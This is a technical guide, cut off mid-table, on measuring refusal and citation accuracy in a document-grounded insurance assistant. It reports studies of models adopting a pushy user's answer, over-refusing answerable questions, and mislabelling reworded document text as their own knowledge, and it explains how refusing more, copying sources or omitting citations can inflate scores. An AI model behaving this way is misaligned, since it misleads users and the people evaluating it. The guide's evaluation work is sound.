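The trained model refused 12.0% of 258 test questions from three financial institutions, while its untrained base refused 4.3% and GPT-4.1 refused 20.2%. Katerenchuk and colleagues call the base model's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's excessive. But these rates are hard to judge without knowing how many questions deserved a refusal, and the researchers report only that "some" did.

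In another of its results, a version trained on all the data at once refused 120 of the 258 questions (46.5%), and 39% of those refusals, or about 47, were correct. So at least 47 questions, or 18%, must have been unanswerable.

| Model | Questions refused | Fewest unanswerable questions it can have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 11 (4.3%) | 36 |
| FinRAG-12B | 31 (12.0%) | 16 |
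| GPT-4.1 | 52 (20.2%) | 0 |

The last column assumes that there were exactly 47 unanswerable questions and that every refusal was correct, which favours all three models. GPT-4.1's rate is close to the minimum share of unanswerable questions, so nothing here shows that it refused too often. It may have refused the wrong questions, but we can't tell from the rate alone.

FinRAG-12B must have answered at least a third of the unanswerable questions, and probably more. The paper also tested a version trained in the same two stages, which refused 34 questions (13.2%). Only about 19 of those refusals (56%) were correct, and the other 15 were for answerable questions. At least 47 questions were unanswerable, so this version failed to refuse roughly 60% or more of them.

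The paper's main accuracy score doesn't show this because it covers only answerable questions. A version trained without the bank's own data scored 0.972, the highest of any trained version, but refused only one question in 258.

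## Writing refusals and keeping general knowledge out

An assistant can correctly decide to refuse and then write a reply that answers the question anyway. Here are two replies to the policyholder who asks whether she is covered for earthquakes.

| Drifting reply | Sound reply |
|---|---|
| "Your booklet doesn't mention earthquakes. Home policies usually exclude them, but you can often buy extra cover. See page 31 on cracked walls." | "I searched the current home booklet and found nothing about earthquakes, so I can't tell you whether your policy covers them. The closest page is about cracked walls (page 31), but it doesn't mention earthquakes. The claims team can check your full policy. Their number is on your schedule." |

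The drifting reply starts well, but its next sentence comes entirely from general knowledge, and the page reference after that sentence makes it look as if it came from the booklet.

### How general knowledge gets into a reply

A word like "usually" doesn't turn a claim into a refusal. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as an unsupported claim, even if it is true.

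Models also fill gaps when the reference material answers only part of a question. In the same pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B received material that covered one, two or all three parts of a question. When the prompt didn't tell them to stay within the material, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama did so for 90%. The cases were designed to invite such claims. In one, the material stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge but not what it covers, so it was easy to conclude that their healthcare is then free.

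A page that answers too broadly can also lead a model to answer when it should refuse. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats. Some pages named only the family the disease belongs to, and others named neither the disease nor its family. Models refused 13.8 percentage points less often with the family name than with neither, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. When the models wrote their own answers, none gave the exact disease from a page that named only the family, so the effect on ordinary replies is uncertain. The question about a laptop limit is similar because the booklet gives only a limit for all contents.

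General knowledge is harder to notice when the assistant adds it as a definition. Suppose the assistant correctly answers "14 days (page 23)" and adds that water damage includes leaks, floods and rain through the roof. If the booklet treats floods separately, the definition is wrong, but the correct citation beside it makes the error easy to miss.

A model can also overstate the source's claims. In the pilot, models turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no" and presented a test score that most programmes require as the score needed. This was the main failure that remained after the models were instructed to use only the material. Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as the judge, still found an added or strengthened claim in 17% of Haiku's answers to the covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

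Some users won't accept a refusal and reply, "Just tell me roughly." *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with users who kept pushing an answer. The models adopted the answer 15.0% of the time when users simply repeated it, and slightly less often when users made fallacious or emotional arguments. In 84.0% of the conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer, it did so right after the first push. These users weren't asking about documents, so the rates may not carry over, but an insurer should follow every refusal in its tests with at least one push. The assistant's second reply should repeat the refusal and the contact details, without giving a rough estimate.

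In a long conversation, the instruction at the top competes with more and more text. *StateWise* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the user's active instructions at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. Stronger models decline less. In *SEQUOR* (2026), the best model's accuracy fell by up to 12% over 50 turns in three of the set-ups. *Drift No More?* (2025) disputes that the decline is steady and treats drift as fluctuating within limits. Builders still need to test late turns in either case. *MTRAG* (2025), a test of conversations about documents, found that all models struggled especially on unanswerable questions and in later turns.

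*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) traces part of this problem to the step that rewrites the user's words as a search query. If the policyholder asks "And if I was away?" and the software searches for only those words, it may miss the page on unoccupied homes, and the model may then answer from general knowledge.

### What to put in a refusal

In a good refusal, the assistant tells the policyholder what it searched, what it didn't find, which page (if any) comes closest to answering her question, and where to ask next. Naming the booklet and its edition matters because she may have other documents, such as a schedule or an optional extra, that the assistant can't see.

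Code can supply most of this. In *PassiveQA* (2026), the software works out why to refuse before the model writes anything, and it distinguishes a topic that is absent from one that is covered but lacks the needed detail. For the laptop question, the refusal could then be "The booklet has a limit for all contents (page 15) but no separate limit for laptops."

In the test by Rayeed and colleagues, a nearly relevant page often led models to guess. It is therefore safer for the software to add a link to the nearest page after the model has written the refusal than to ask the model to discuss that page. If the page only shares a few words with the question, the software should leave the link out.

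"Not found in these documents" and "not covered by your policy" are different statements. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, between passages that support a claim, those that contradict it, and those that do neither. The assistant needs a page that excludes earthquakes before it can tell the policyholder that she isn't covered for them.

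Some insurance policies cover only the events they list, so an event that isn't mentioned is probably not covered. Others cover everything except the listed exclusions, in which case an unmentioned event may be covered. If the booklet states that its list of insured events is complete, the assistant can answer the question and cite both that page and the list. Otherwise it should report only that it found no mention of the event.

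Giving a reason makes an occasional refusal more acceptable. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each from a simulated assistant. When two of the 18 were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The reasons were a single clause, such as not finding enough relevant information, and didn't suggest a page to read or a person to contact. A fuller refusal might raise satisfaction more, but good wording probably can't make up for refusing too often.

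### Answering one half and refusing the other

For the question about burst pipes and earthquakes, the software should run a separate search for each part, because a single search could return five passages about pipes. The assistant then answers or refuses each part in its own sentence:

"Yes, the policy covers damage from burst pipes (page 19). I found nothing in the booklet about earthquakes, so I can't tell you whether it covers them."

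The refusal should be as prominent as the answer, or the user may read the "yes" as applying to both parts of the question. The instruction should also mention partial answers. The sentence that worked in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* told the model to use only the material and to say which part of the question, if any, the material didn't cover. With this instruction, Haiku never withheld an answer that the material contained, while Llama withheld answers to 7% of the covered parts.

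A support checker can wrongly penalise a good partial answer, because no passage supports a sentence like "I found nothing about earthquakes." In the pilot, a standard checker called RAGAS marked down all 20 replies it was tested on, including five that a person had judged clean, partly because it treated admissions of missing information as unsupported claims. The software should therefore exempt refusal sentences from the check, but only if they contain no other claim.

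### The page-removal test

To find out whether the assistant really refuses when the booklet has no answer, the insurer can delete an answer and ask for it.

1. Choose a question that the assistant answers correctly, such as the one about the 14-day limit.
2. Delete the page that holds the answer from the search index, along with every other passage that states it.
3. Ask again in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answer, and with any stored replies cleared.
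4. Count anything other than a refusal as a failure, even if the answer is "14 days".

The second step is harder than it sounds because the answer may also appear in other passages. In one dataset of their Wikipedia test, Chandradevan and colleagues had 748 questions whose answers the search could find. After they deleted the source articles, the answers to 491 of them still appeared in the top 50 passages, so they dropped those questions. In the insurer's index, the 14-day limit might remain in an overlapping passage, a summary at the front or a list of frequently asked questions. Before blaming the model for answering "14 days", the insurer should search the remaining text for the limit.

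The result also depends on what text remains. In the test by Rayeed and colleagues, the refusal rate was 17.4 points lower when an exact disease name was replaced with its family name than when the sentence was deleted. The insurer should therefore run a second version in which the page stays but "within 14 days" becomes "promptly". An assistant that passes only the first, easier version will struggle with real booklets, which contain many passages that almost answer a question but don't.

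*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents an open-source library for running the removal test. The library breaks documents into single facts, has a model write a question and answer for each, and filters out pairs that are too similar. It then withholds one pair at a time and asks the model that pair's question, giving it some or all of the other pairs. Because the correct response is always a refusal, nobody has to write an answer key. A judging model decides whether each reply is a refusal, and the best judge disagreed with human labels on 4 of 338 replies.

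They tested it with GPT-4o on 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. The table shows how often it correctly refused.

| What the model received | Told to cite a fact or write "no citation" | Also told to use only the context |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | Not tested |
| All the other pairs | 26.6% | 49.2% |
| The five most similar pairs | 40.2% | 60.7% |

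With the five most similar pairs, the stricter prompt reduced the number of answers from 198 to 130. Foo and colleagues graded 139 of the 198 answers and 87 of the 130 as mostly incorrect. So even with the stricter prompt, about a quarter of all the questions got a mostly incorrect answer.

The model refused less often when it had all the other pairs, but under the stricter prompt the share of its answers that were at least partly right fell from 33.1% to 25.0%. The extra material seems mostly to have led the model to answer without the information it needed. Some of the pairs may have contained the withheld answer, since the filter only removes close matches, but if that were the main reason for the drop in refusals, more of the answers should have been right.

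Refusal rates under the stricter prompt with five pairs ranged from 50.9% for pensions to 83.6% for driving rules. On health insurance, the closest subject to the insurer's, the model refused 20 of 29 questions with the stricter prompt and 21 with the simpler one. The set is too small to show that the stricter prompt made no difference there, but rates vary too much between subjects for an insurer to rely on one measured on a different subject. GPT-4o is also old, so the method is now more useful than the numbers.

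### What reduces drift, and by how much

An instruction to stay within the documents takes a minute to add, but its measured effect varies enormously.

| Model and setting | Unanswerable questions answered without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, short reference material | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short reference material | 90% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, five question-and-answer pairs | 60% | 39% |
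| Claude Haiku 4.5, Wikipedia search | 62% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Wikipedia search | 83% | 68% |

The first two rows count parts of questions, and the last two are averages over two datasets. Haiku appears twice, with almost opposite results, so the setting must matter a lot. Missing information is probably easy to notice in short, tidy material, while search results look like possible answers. The wording of the instruction also differed.

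For Opus 5.5, the instruction mainly removed answers from memory that were correct and therefore harmless. These fell from 41% of the questions to 26%, while wrong answers from memory fell only from 51% to 47%.

The instruction fails more often when a passage is misleading. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage supported a wrong answer. The insurer's older edition is such a passage, and the remedy is to keep it out of the search. The models also had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain" in every reply, which may help explain why they did so well when evidence was missing. A field like this is easy to add to a product.

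A message from the search tool can get models to refuse unanswerable questions more often than an instruction in the prompt can. Chandradevan and colleagues had the tool return a short notice instead of passages whenever the index held no answer. Two Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5 refused 24.4% of the unanswerable questions on average with the ordinary tool, 32.3% with the prompt instruction and 83.7% with a notice that nothing reliable had been found. When the notice also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", they refused 92.5%. With a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, they refused only 29.2%, so the software should remove weak passages instead of adding a warning to them.

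The explanatory notice had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which refused just 3.2% of the time when given it. The prompt worked better on them. Both measures are simple, so an insurer can use them together. The experiment also gave the tool perfect information about which questions were unanswerable, but real detectors miss many of them.

In long conversations, the software can repeat the instruction next to the latest question. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models playing students with attention difficulties, across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full instructions reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Corrections written by a second model, based on errors in the latest turns, reduced it by 87%. These figures are only a rough guide, because playing a character is a different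 task from staying within a booklet. In *StateWise*, asking a small model to keep its own list of the rules backfired because the model omitted some rules and invented others.

Requiring a citation on every sentence makes outside knowledge easier to catch, since code can delete a sentence like "Home policies usually exclude them" if it has no citation, but it doesn't stop the model from using that knowledge. In *Know Or Not*, the prompt that asked for a citation but didn't forbid outside knowledge still got answers to about 60% of the unanswerable questions. A model can also cite the page on cracked walls for a claim about earthquakes, so the support check is still needed.

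Decoding methods change how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Context-aware decoding compares the probabilities with and without the passages, and favours words that the passages made more likely:

score = (1 + α) × log(probability with passages) − α × log(probability without passages)

Suppose the model gives "14" a probability of 0.5 with the passages and 0.1 without them, and "30" a probability of 0.4 with them and 0.6 without. Under ordinary decoding, "14" is slightly more likely. With α = 1, the method scores "14" at 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.5 and "30" at 0.4² / 0.6 ≈ 0.27, so "14" becomes about nine times as likely as "30". This should help when the booklet contradicts the model's memory. It helps less with the earthquake question, because it may just make words from the page on cracked walls more likely.

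In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), restricting the model to real quotations, which can improve citations, left refusals almost unchanged. With Llama-3.1 and several passages, accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions was 83.2% both with and without the constraint. Both methods also require more control over word probabilities than many commercial models allow.

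Training a model to refuse has a large effect, but the model may also refuse questions it should answer, as the previous section showed. An insurer should start with the prompt instruction, the decision field and the search notice, and run the page-removal test after adding each one.

### A strict policy or a labelled one

All of this assumes that the insurer wants general knowledge kept out. A strict policy allows only what the documents support. A labelled policy also allows general knowledge if the reply marks it, as in "The booklet doesn't mention earthquakes. This is general information and not from your policy, but many home policies exclude earthquake damage."

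The strict policy deprives users of some useful help. If the booklet uses the word "excess" without defining it, a strict assistant can't explain that it means the part of a claim the policyholder pays herself. She may then ask a general chatbot, which has no access to her insurance policy and won't label its answer. The firm gets more calls and less satisfied users. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

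That doesn't justify giving wrong answers, and overall ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions of the assistant that refused and the one that never did. The participants also had nothing at stake. A policyholder who loses a claim because of the assistant's confident guess would presumably be less forgiving. People with a stronger need for definite answers preferred the assistant that never refused, but were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

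Letting the assistant use general knowledge if it labels it keeps the assistant helpful, but puts more of the risk on the user, who has to notice the label and remember it. For example, the assistant may say that many home policies exclude earthquakes, when this insurer sells earthquake cover described in a separate document. The firm then has to deal with a customer who didn't claim because its assistant discouraged her.

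Statements with no supporting page also need checking, and a web search is a poor substitute for the page. When Foo and colleagues had a Gemini model with web search check GPT-4o's answers, it classed 59% of the mostly incorrect ones as factual. With no context, only 24% of GPT-4o's answers to their policy questions were at least partly right.

Research on labelling is encouraging but limited. In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 examples to train two Llama models to support each statement with either an extract from a document or a passage written from memory with a confidence score. The table gives results for questions where the documents lacked the answer but the model had shown that it knew the answer.

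| Model | Correct answers | Average gap between confidence and truth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 49.3% | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 62.2% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 57.3% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 75.6% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.3% | 22 points |

Training helped considerably, but the best model still failed on about a quarter of these questions, even though it supposedly knew the answers. The statements usually followed from the memory passages they cited (90% of the time for the trained 70B model), but this is weak evidence because the model wrote both the statements and the passages.

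When the documents supplied knowledge that a model lacked, the model sometimes reworded a document and falsely labelled the passage as its own knowledge. Training reduced this from 14.3% to 5.4% of the memory passages for the smaller model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the larger one. Shen and colleagues didn't penalise this rewording, because a good rewording can help the reader.

Asking a model afterwards where its answer came from is also only a partial solution. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models one-sentence documents and simple factual questions, then asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. In most conditions, both the answer and the reported source were as expected at least 92% of the time. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report, so the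 model wasn't just rereading the text but relying on internal state left over from answering. However, the experiments can't distinguish using the evidence from merely having it available, and they don't show that such reports are reliable in general.

A firm that chooses the labelled policy should therefore let software assign the labels. The software adds a page number to each sentence that passes the support check, and either labels any other claim as general information or deletes it. This shows the policyholder which sentences she can look up, although it doesn't prove where the model got them.

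For an insurer, the strict policy is the better choice for anything about cover, limits, deadlines or claims. The insurer can recover much of the helpfulness it loses by adding a short, staff-approved glossary to the documents. The assistant can then explain what an excess is and cite a page for it.

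## Measuring citation and refusal accuracy

The insurer can't tell whether a new prompt or a stricter threshold has helped until it measures how often the assistant answers correctly, cites the right page and refuses when it should. It needs a test set for this, which is a fixed list of questions for which people have worked out the proper reply in advance.

### Building the test set

The questions should come from real policyholders, in their own words. Staff who write questions with the booklet open tend to reuse its wording, which makes the search look better than it is. Before launch, helpline records and emails are the best source. The organisers of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, took questions from Bing search logs. They collected them close to the test date to keep them current and reduce the risk of leaks (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support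 Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*).

The organisers wanted questions several sentences long for the following year's test but had no ready supply. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used software to write the questions from clusters of related short queries. An insurer can also fill gaps in its test questions this way, but it should score the generated questions separately.

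A set of 200 questions might look like this:

| Group | Questions | What the answer key contains |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on one page | 80 | The answer and its page |
| Answer spread over several pages | 40 | Each fact needed and its page |
| Older edition gives a different answer | 30 | The current page, with the old one marked as wrong |
| On the subject but not in the documents | 40 | "Refuse" |
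| Off the subject | 10 | "Refuse" |

Before labelling a question unanswerable, someone has to search the whole booklet, not just the retrieved passages. That person may miss the answer, so if the assistant answers a question labelled unanswerable, someone should read the cited page before counting the response as a missed refusal.

A quarter of these questions are unanswerable. That may be a far larger share than in real traffic, but it is deliberate. If one real question in ten is unanswerable, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 20, too few to measure refusal accuracy reliably. The insurer still has to know the share of unanswerable questions in both the test set and real traffic, because some results depend on it.

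The TREC organisers removed about a million near-duplicates from a collection of 12 million web documents. An insurer should instead keep near-duplicates, such as the older edition, in its test if the live index contains them.

The insurer should take edition labels from its own publishing records rather than ask a model which edition is in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell that a cited document had been replaced. With a correct record of replacements, the judges did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When some replacements were missing from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of them than when they had only the texts, and they usually missed them without comment.

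The pages in the answer key are called gold pages. Often more than one page states the same fact. If the 14-day rule is on file page 27 and also in a summary on file page 6, the key should list the two as interchangeable, or the assistant will lose points for citing a correct page. The easiest way to do this is to list each fact that an answer needs, along with every page that states it.

### Scoring the citations

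Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the most widely copied definitions, along with a benchmark called ALCE. They treat each sentence of an answer as one statement and use an entailment model to check support. This invented answer shows how the scoring works:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers burst pipes. | The page on burst pipes | Full |
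| You have 14 days to report the damage, or 30 if the home was unoccupied. | 27, 28 and the page on cracked walls | Full, from 27 and 28 together |
| You can report it by phone or online. | The page on claims, which mentions only the phone | Partial |
| The excess is the same for every claim. | None | None |

Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and are fully supported by their cited passages combined. Here two of the four statements qualify, so recall is 50%. The last statement fails because it cites no page for the reader to check, even though the booklet contains the rule.

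Citation precision is the share of citations that count as good. A citation is good if its statement passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- The passage doesn't support the statement by itself.
- The statement's other citations still support it without that passage.

Page 27 doesn't support the whole second sentence, but without it the 14-day limit would be unsupported, so it is a good citation. Page 28 is also a good citation. The page on cracked walls is irrelevant. The citation in the third sentence fails because its statement failed. Three of the five citations are good, so precision is 60%.

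If a page supports only part of a statement and the other citations cover the same part, this rule marks the page as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. When Gao and colleagues' method flagged a citation as irrelevant, human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Page-level scores compare the cited pages with the gold pages and need no support checker. Page precision is the share of cited pages that are gold pages. Page recall is the share of needed facts for which the assistant cited at least one acceptable page. For the question about the reporting limit, an answer that cites pages 6 and 28 scores 100% on both. Also citing the page on cracked walls lowers precision to 67%.

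The two kinds of score catch different errors. An answer of "21 days" cited to the older edition passes the ALCE test because the cited page supports it, but it fails the comparison with gold pages. An answer of "21 days (page 27)" cites the right page, so it passes that comparison, but it fails the ALCE test because the claim is wrong and the page doesn't support it.

Coverage is the share of the points a good answer needs that the assistant included. An answer of "14 days", correctly cited, can have perfect precision and recall but cover only one of the two points. The TREC organisers separate "vital" points, which a good answer must contain, from "okay" ones, which are worth having. The exception for unoccupied homes, which the "14 days" answer omits, is surely vital. Papers also use "coverage" to mean the share of questions answered or the share of correct sources cited.

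Separate averages for correctness and citation quality don't show how often an answer has both. If 80% of answers are correct and 80% have good citations, the share with both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, ran a small model on 7,405 questions that needed several documents. Its average citation score was 71.6%, but its answer accuracy was 53.5%. The model often cited the right documents but gave an answer that their scoring marked wrong.

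The insurer therefore needs a joint score that measures the share of answerable questions for which the answer is right and a cited page supports each claim. CiteVQA uses a similar joint score.

### Two hundred questions, scored

Suppose the insurer runs its assistant on the 200 questions. It answers 132 of the 150 answerable ones and 9 of the 50 unanswerable ones. Its 141 answers contain 400 citations, and human judges find that 368 of them support the claims they are attached to. Of the answers, 120 are right, and 105 of those have support for every claim.

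| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision, counting each citation separately | 368 ÷ 400 | 92% |
| Correct answers among answerable questions | 120 ÷ 150 | 80% |
| Joint score | 105 ÷ 150 | 70% |
| False refusals | 18 ÷ 150 | 12% |
| Missed refusals | 9 ÷ 50 | 18% |

A policyholder with an answerable question gets a correct and fully supported answer only 70% of the time, although a product page might advertise the 92% citation precision. The other 45 answerable questions led to 18 refusals, 12 wrong answers and 15 correct answers with at least one unsupported claim. Citation precision leaves out refusals, and a wrong answer can have good citations if, for example, it gives the general rule to someone who needed the exception.

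The breakdown also helps the insurer decide what to fix. Repairing the citations in those 15 answers would raise the joint score to 80% at most. Fixing the 18 refusals could raise it more, but the insurer first has to check whether the search missed the page or the model refused even though the search had found it.

Fifty unanswerable questions give only a rough estimate of missed refusals. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* questions is the Wilson formula:

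(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval for 9 out of 50 is about 10% to 31%. The insurer can't tell from this test whether its assistant answers one unanswerable question in ten or nearly one in three. With 200 unanswerable questions and the same rate, the interval would be 13% to 24%. The joint score of 70% has an interval of about 62% to 77%.

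The 400 citations come from only 141 answers, and citations in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. The formula assumes independent cases, so it gives too narrow an interval for citations. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own claim-level tests.

As with the support checker's flags, the share of refusals that are correct depends on the mix of cases. In the test, 41 of the 59 refusals (69%) were correct. If only one real question in ten is unanswerable, the same error rates would produce 82 correct refusals and 108 false ones in 1,000 questions, so 43% of refusals would be correct.

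### Raising a score without improving the assistant

Refusing more often is the easiest way to improve any score that covers only the answers given. Suppose a stricter cut-off makes the assistant refuse 40 more answerable questions. Before the change, it answered 10 of them wrongly, 10 with an unsupported claim and 20 perfectly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given to answerable questions | 132 | 92 |
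| Right, among those answers | 91% | 98% |
| Right and fully supported, among those answers | 80% | 92% |
| Joint score, over all 150 answerable questions | 70% | 57% |
| False refusals | 12% | 39% |

The joint score exposes this because it counts a false refusal as a failure. But an assistant can also raise its joint score by guessing at every question instead of refusing, so the insurer has to read the score together with the missed refusal rate.

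An assistant can also get high citation scores by copying its sources, even when the copied text doesn't answer the question. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, while ChatGPT's recall was 73.6%. A version that copied only the first two sentences scored 98.7% on both measures. It read as fluently as ChatGPT's answers but contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. It is often good for an insurer to quote the booklet, as long as the quotation answers the question.

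Citing many pages raises recall, because the joined passages are more likely to contain the support. If the assistant cites all ten retrieved pages after every sentence, page recall is as high as it can be, but the policyholder has to search the pages herself. ALCE limits each statement to three citations and penalises irrelevant ones. The 2024 TREC test allowed up to 20 citations per sentence, but the judges read only the first to save money, so extra citations didn't lower a system's score.

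The opposite trick is to leave claims uncited when they are hard to support. If the insurer's assistant dropped its 32 bad citations but kept the claims, its citation precision would rise from 92% to 100%. One TREC entry scored 0.698 for support when the judges counted only sentences with citations, and 0.445 when they counted every sentence.

Xu and colleagues measured the same effect across 12 models in *CiteEval*. LongCite-9B, a model trained specifically to cite, left about 44% of its statements without a citation. It scored 0.564 under strict scoring, which penalised uncited statements that needed a source, and 0.843 under lenient scoring, which ignored them. GPT-3.5-turbo beat it by 0.16 under strict scoring but fell behind it under lenient scoring. The top-scoring model also changed, from Llama-3-70b to GPT-4o. Longer answers tended to have more missing citations, so lenient scoring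 favours models that give longer answers.

A score can also rise because the product uses the scoring model to choose its answers, as may have happened with VeriCite. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, recall rose by 8.6 points when scored automatically but by only 4.6 when scored by people. If a support checker already filters the assistant's answers, the insurer should have people or a different checker score the results.

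### How far judges agree

Every support score depends on someone's judgement of what a page supports. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can mislead when nearly every claim is supported. In one test in *ragR* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 1 of 30 statements, but kappa was 0. One annotator had marked all 30 as supported and the other had marked 29, so the formula expected 29 agreements by chance. The insurer should report raw agreement as well.

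People can agree well on citation ratings when they have detailed instructions and practice. After three pilot rounds, Xu and colleagues had three people rate the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.774 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for more than two raters.

The TREC study is less reassuring. Thakur and colleagues had human judges and GPT-4o label how well cited passages supported 6,742 sentences, choosing full, partial or no support for each sentence and its passage. The human and GPT-4o labels matched for 56% of the pairs. Given how often the humans and GPT-4o used each label, about 34% would match by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. The human judges chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%. If partial support counts as half, the same citations score 53% with the human labels and 64% with GPT-4o's.

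On another set of questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the increase may be because the label helped judges spot details, but people also tend to go along with a suggestion. The insurer's judges should choose their own labels before seeing the model's.

When GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, either could be wrong. An independent person re-read 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. Where the original judges had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. The original judges sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage, or apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or chose "partial" for a passage that shared only the theme. One person's view of the disputed cases doesn't establish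 that GPT-4o is the better judge overall, and the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree on an ordinary pair.

Human and model judges agree more on rankings than on single claims. The human and GPT-4o rankings of the 45 competing systems had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. A model judge may therefore be good enough to tell which of two quite different assistants cites better, even though its verdict on any one claim is doubtful.

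How well an automatic score agrees with human judges also depends on what the judges are asked. Gao and colleagues asked people whether the cited passages fully supported a statement, and their automatic recall score matched the answers fairly well (kappa 0.698). Xu and colleagues asked for an overall rating that also took account of redundant citations and better sources left uncited. The same kind of recall score correlated with those ratings at only 0.41 for single statements and 0.22 for whole answers. Their own scorer reached 0.73 and 0.67, but they built it around the same rating guidelines.

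Answers on specialist subjects can be harder to judge. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotech students and two model judges assessed 100 biomedical outputs, chosen to over-represent difficult cases. Agreement among the four was low on every question, and one model judge hardly agreed with either student on the verdict. The study left the students' disagreements unresolved and did not use a model to settle them.

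*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), a medical study unrelated to the similarly named rewriting system, relied only on an entailment model to assess whether sources supported the citations. Four language models answered 500 biomedical questions from three or five retrieved abstracts, and the entailment model classed only 27–41% of their citations as supported. The rate fell when the models were given more abstracts. Replacing the search results with the known correct documents improved the answers but did little for the citations, so better search alone may not be enough. However, an entailment model unsuited to these abstracts could reject many good citations, which would lower the rate and could hide an improvement, so the study doesn't show that most medical citations are bad.

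Some disagreements come from faults in the test. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, the software had cut off the source text for 49 of 50 sampled claims, and the automatic scorer agreed with the annotators on only 17 of them. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), model judges rated how verifiable an answer's references were without being able to look them up. Their agreement was −0.09, slightly worse than chance, but rose to 0.89 after the judges received a report on which references existed and what those references were about. A judge needs the full cited page and the results of any lookup that code can do.

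Clear rules for hard cases help both people and models. The instructions in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, are a good template for an insurer. The judge may use the user's question to understand the claim, but never as evidence for it. A contradiction on any point outweighs support on the others. When two verdicts seem equally justified, the judge picks the one that gives the claim less credit.

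The insurer could have two people independently label the same 100 claims, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rules, then label a fresh 100. If the model judge agrees with each person about as often as the two agree with each other, it can score the rest while people continue to check a sample. Including extra unsupported claims in the labeled sets would help, because a judge that marks every claim as supported would match the people on 92 of every 100 typical claims.

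### Scores from different papers

Researchers often combine citation precision and recall into one number, F1. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A precision of 90% with a recall of 50% gives an F1 of 64%, and so does the reverse, but the two problems need different fixes. In the first case the assistant leaves half its statements without proper support, and in the second half the pages it cites are useless.

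The same measure can mean different things in different papers. The table scores the four-sentence answer about burst pipes under several published rules. In *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, Wu, Ko and colleagues have a model grade each sentence's support from 1 to 5. We assume here that the grades are 5, 5, 3 and 1.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
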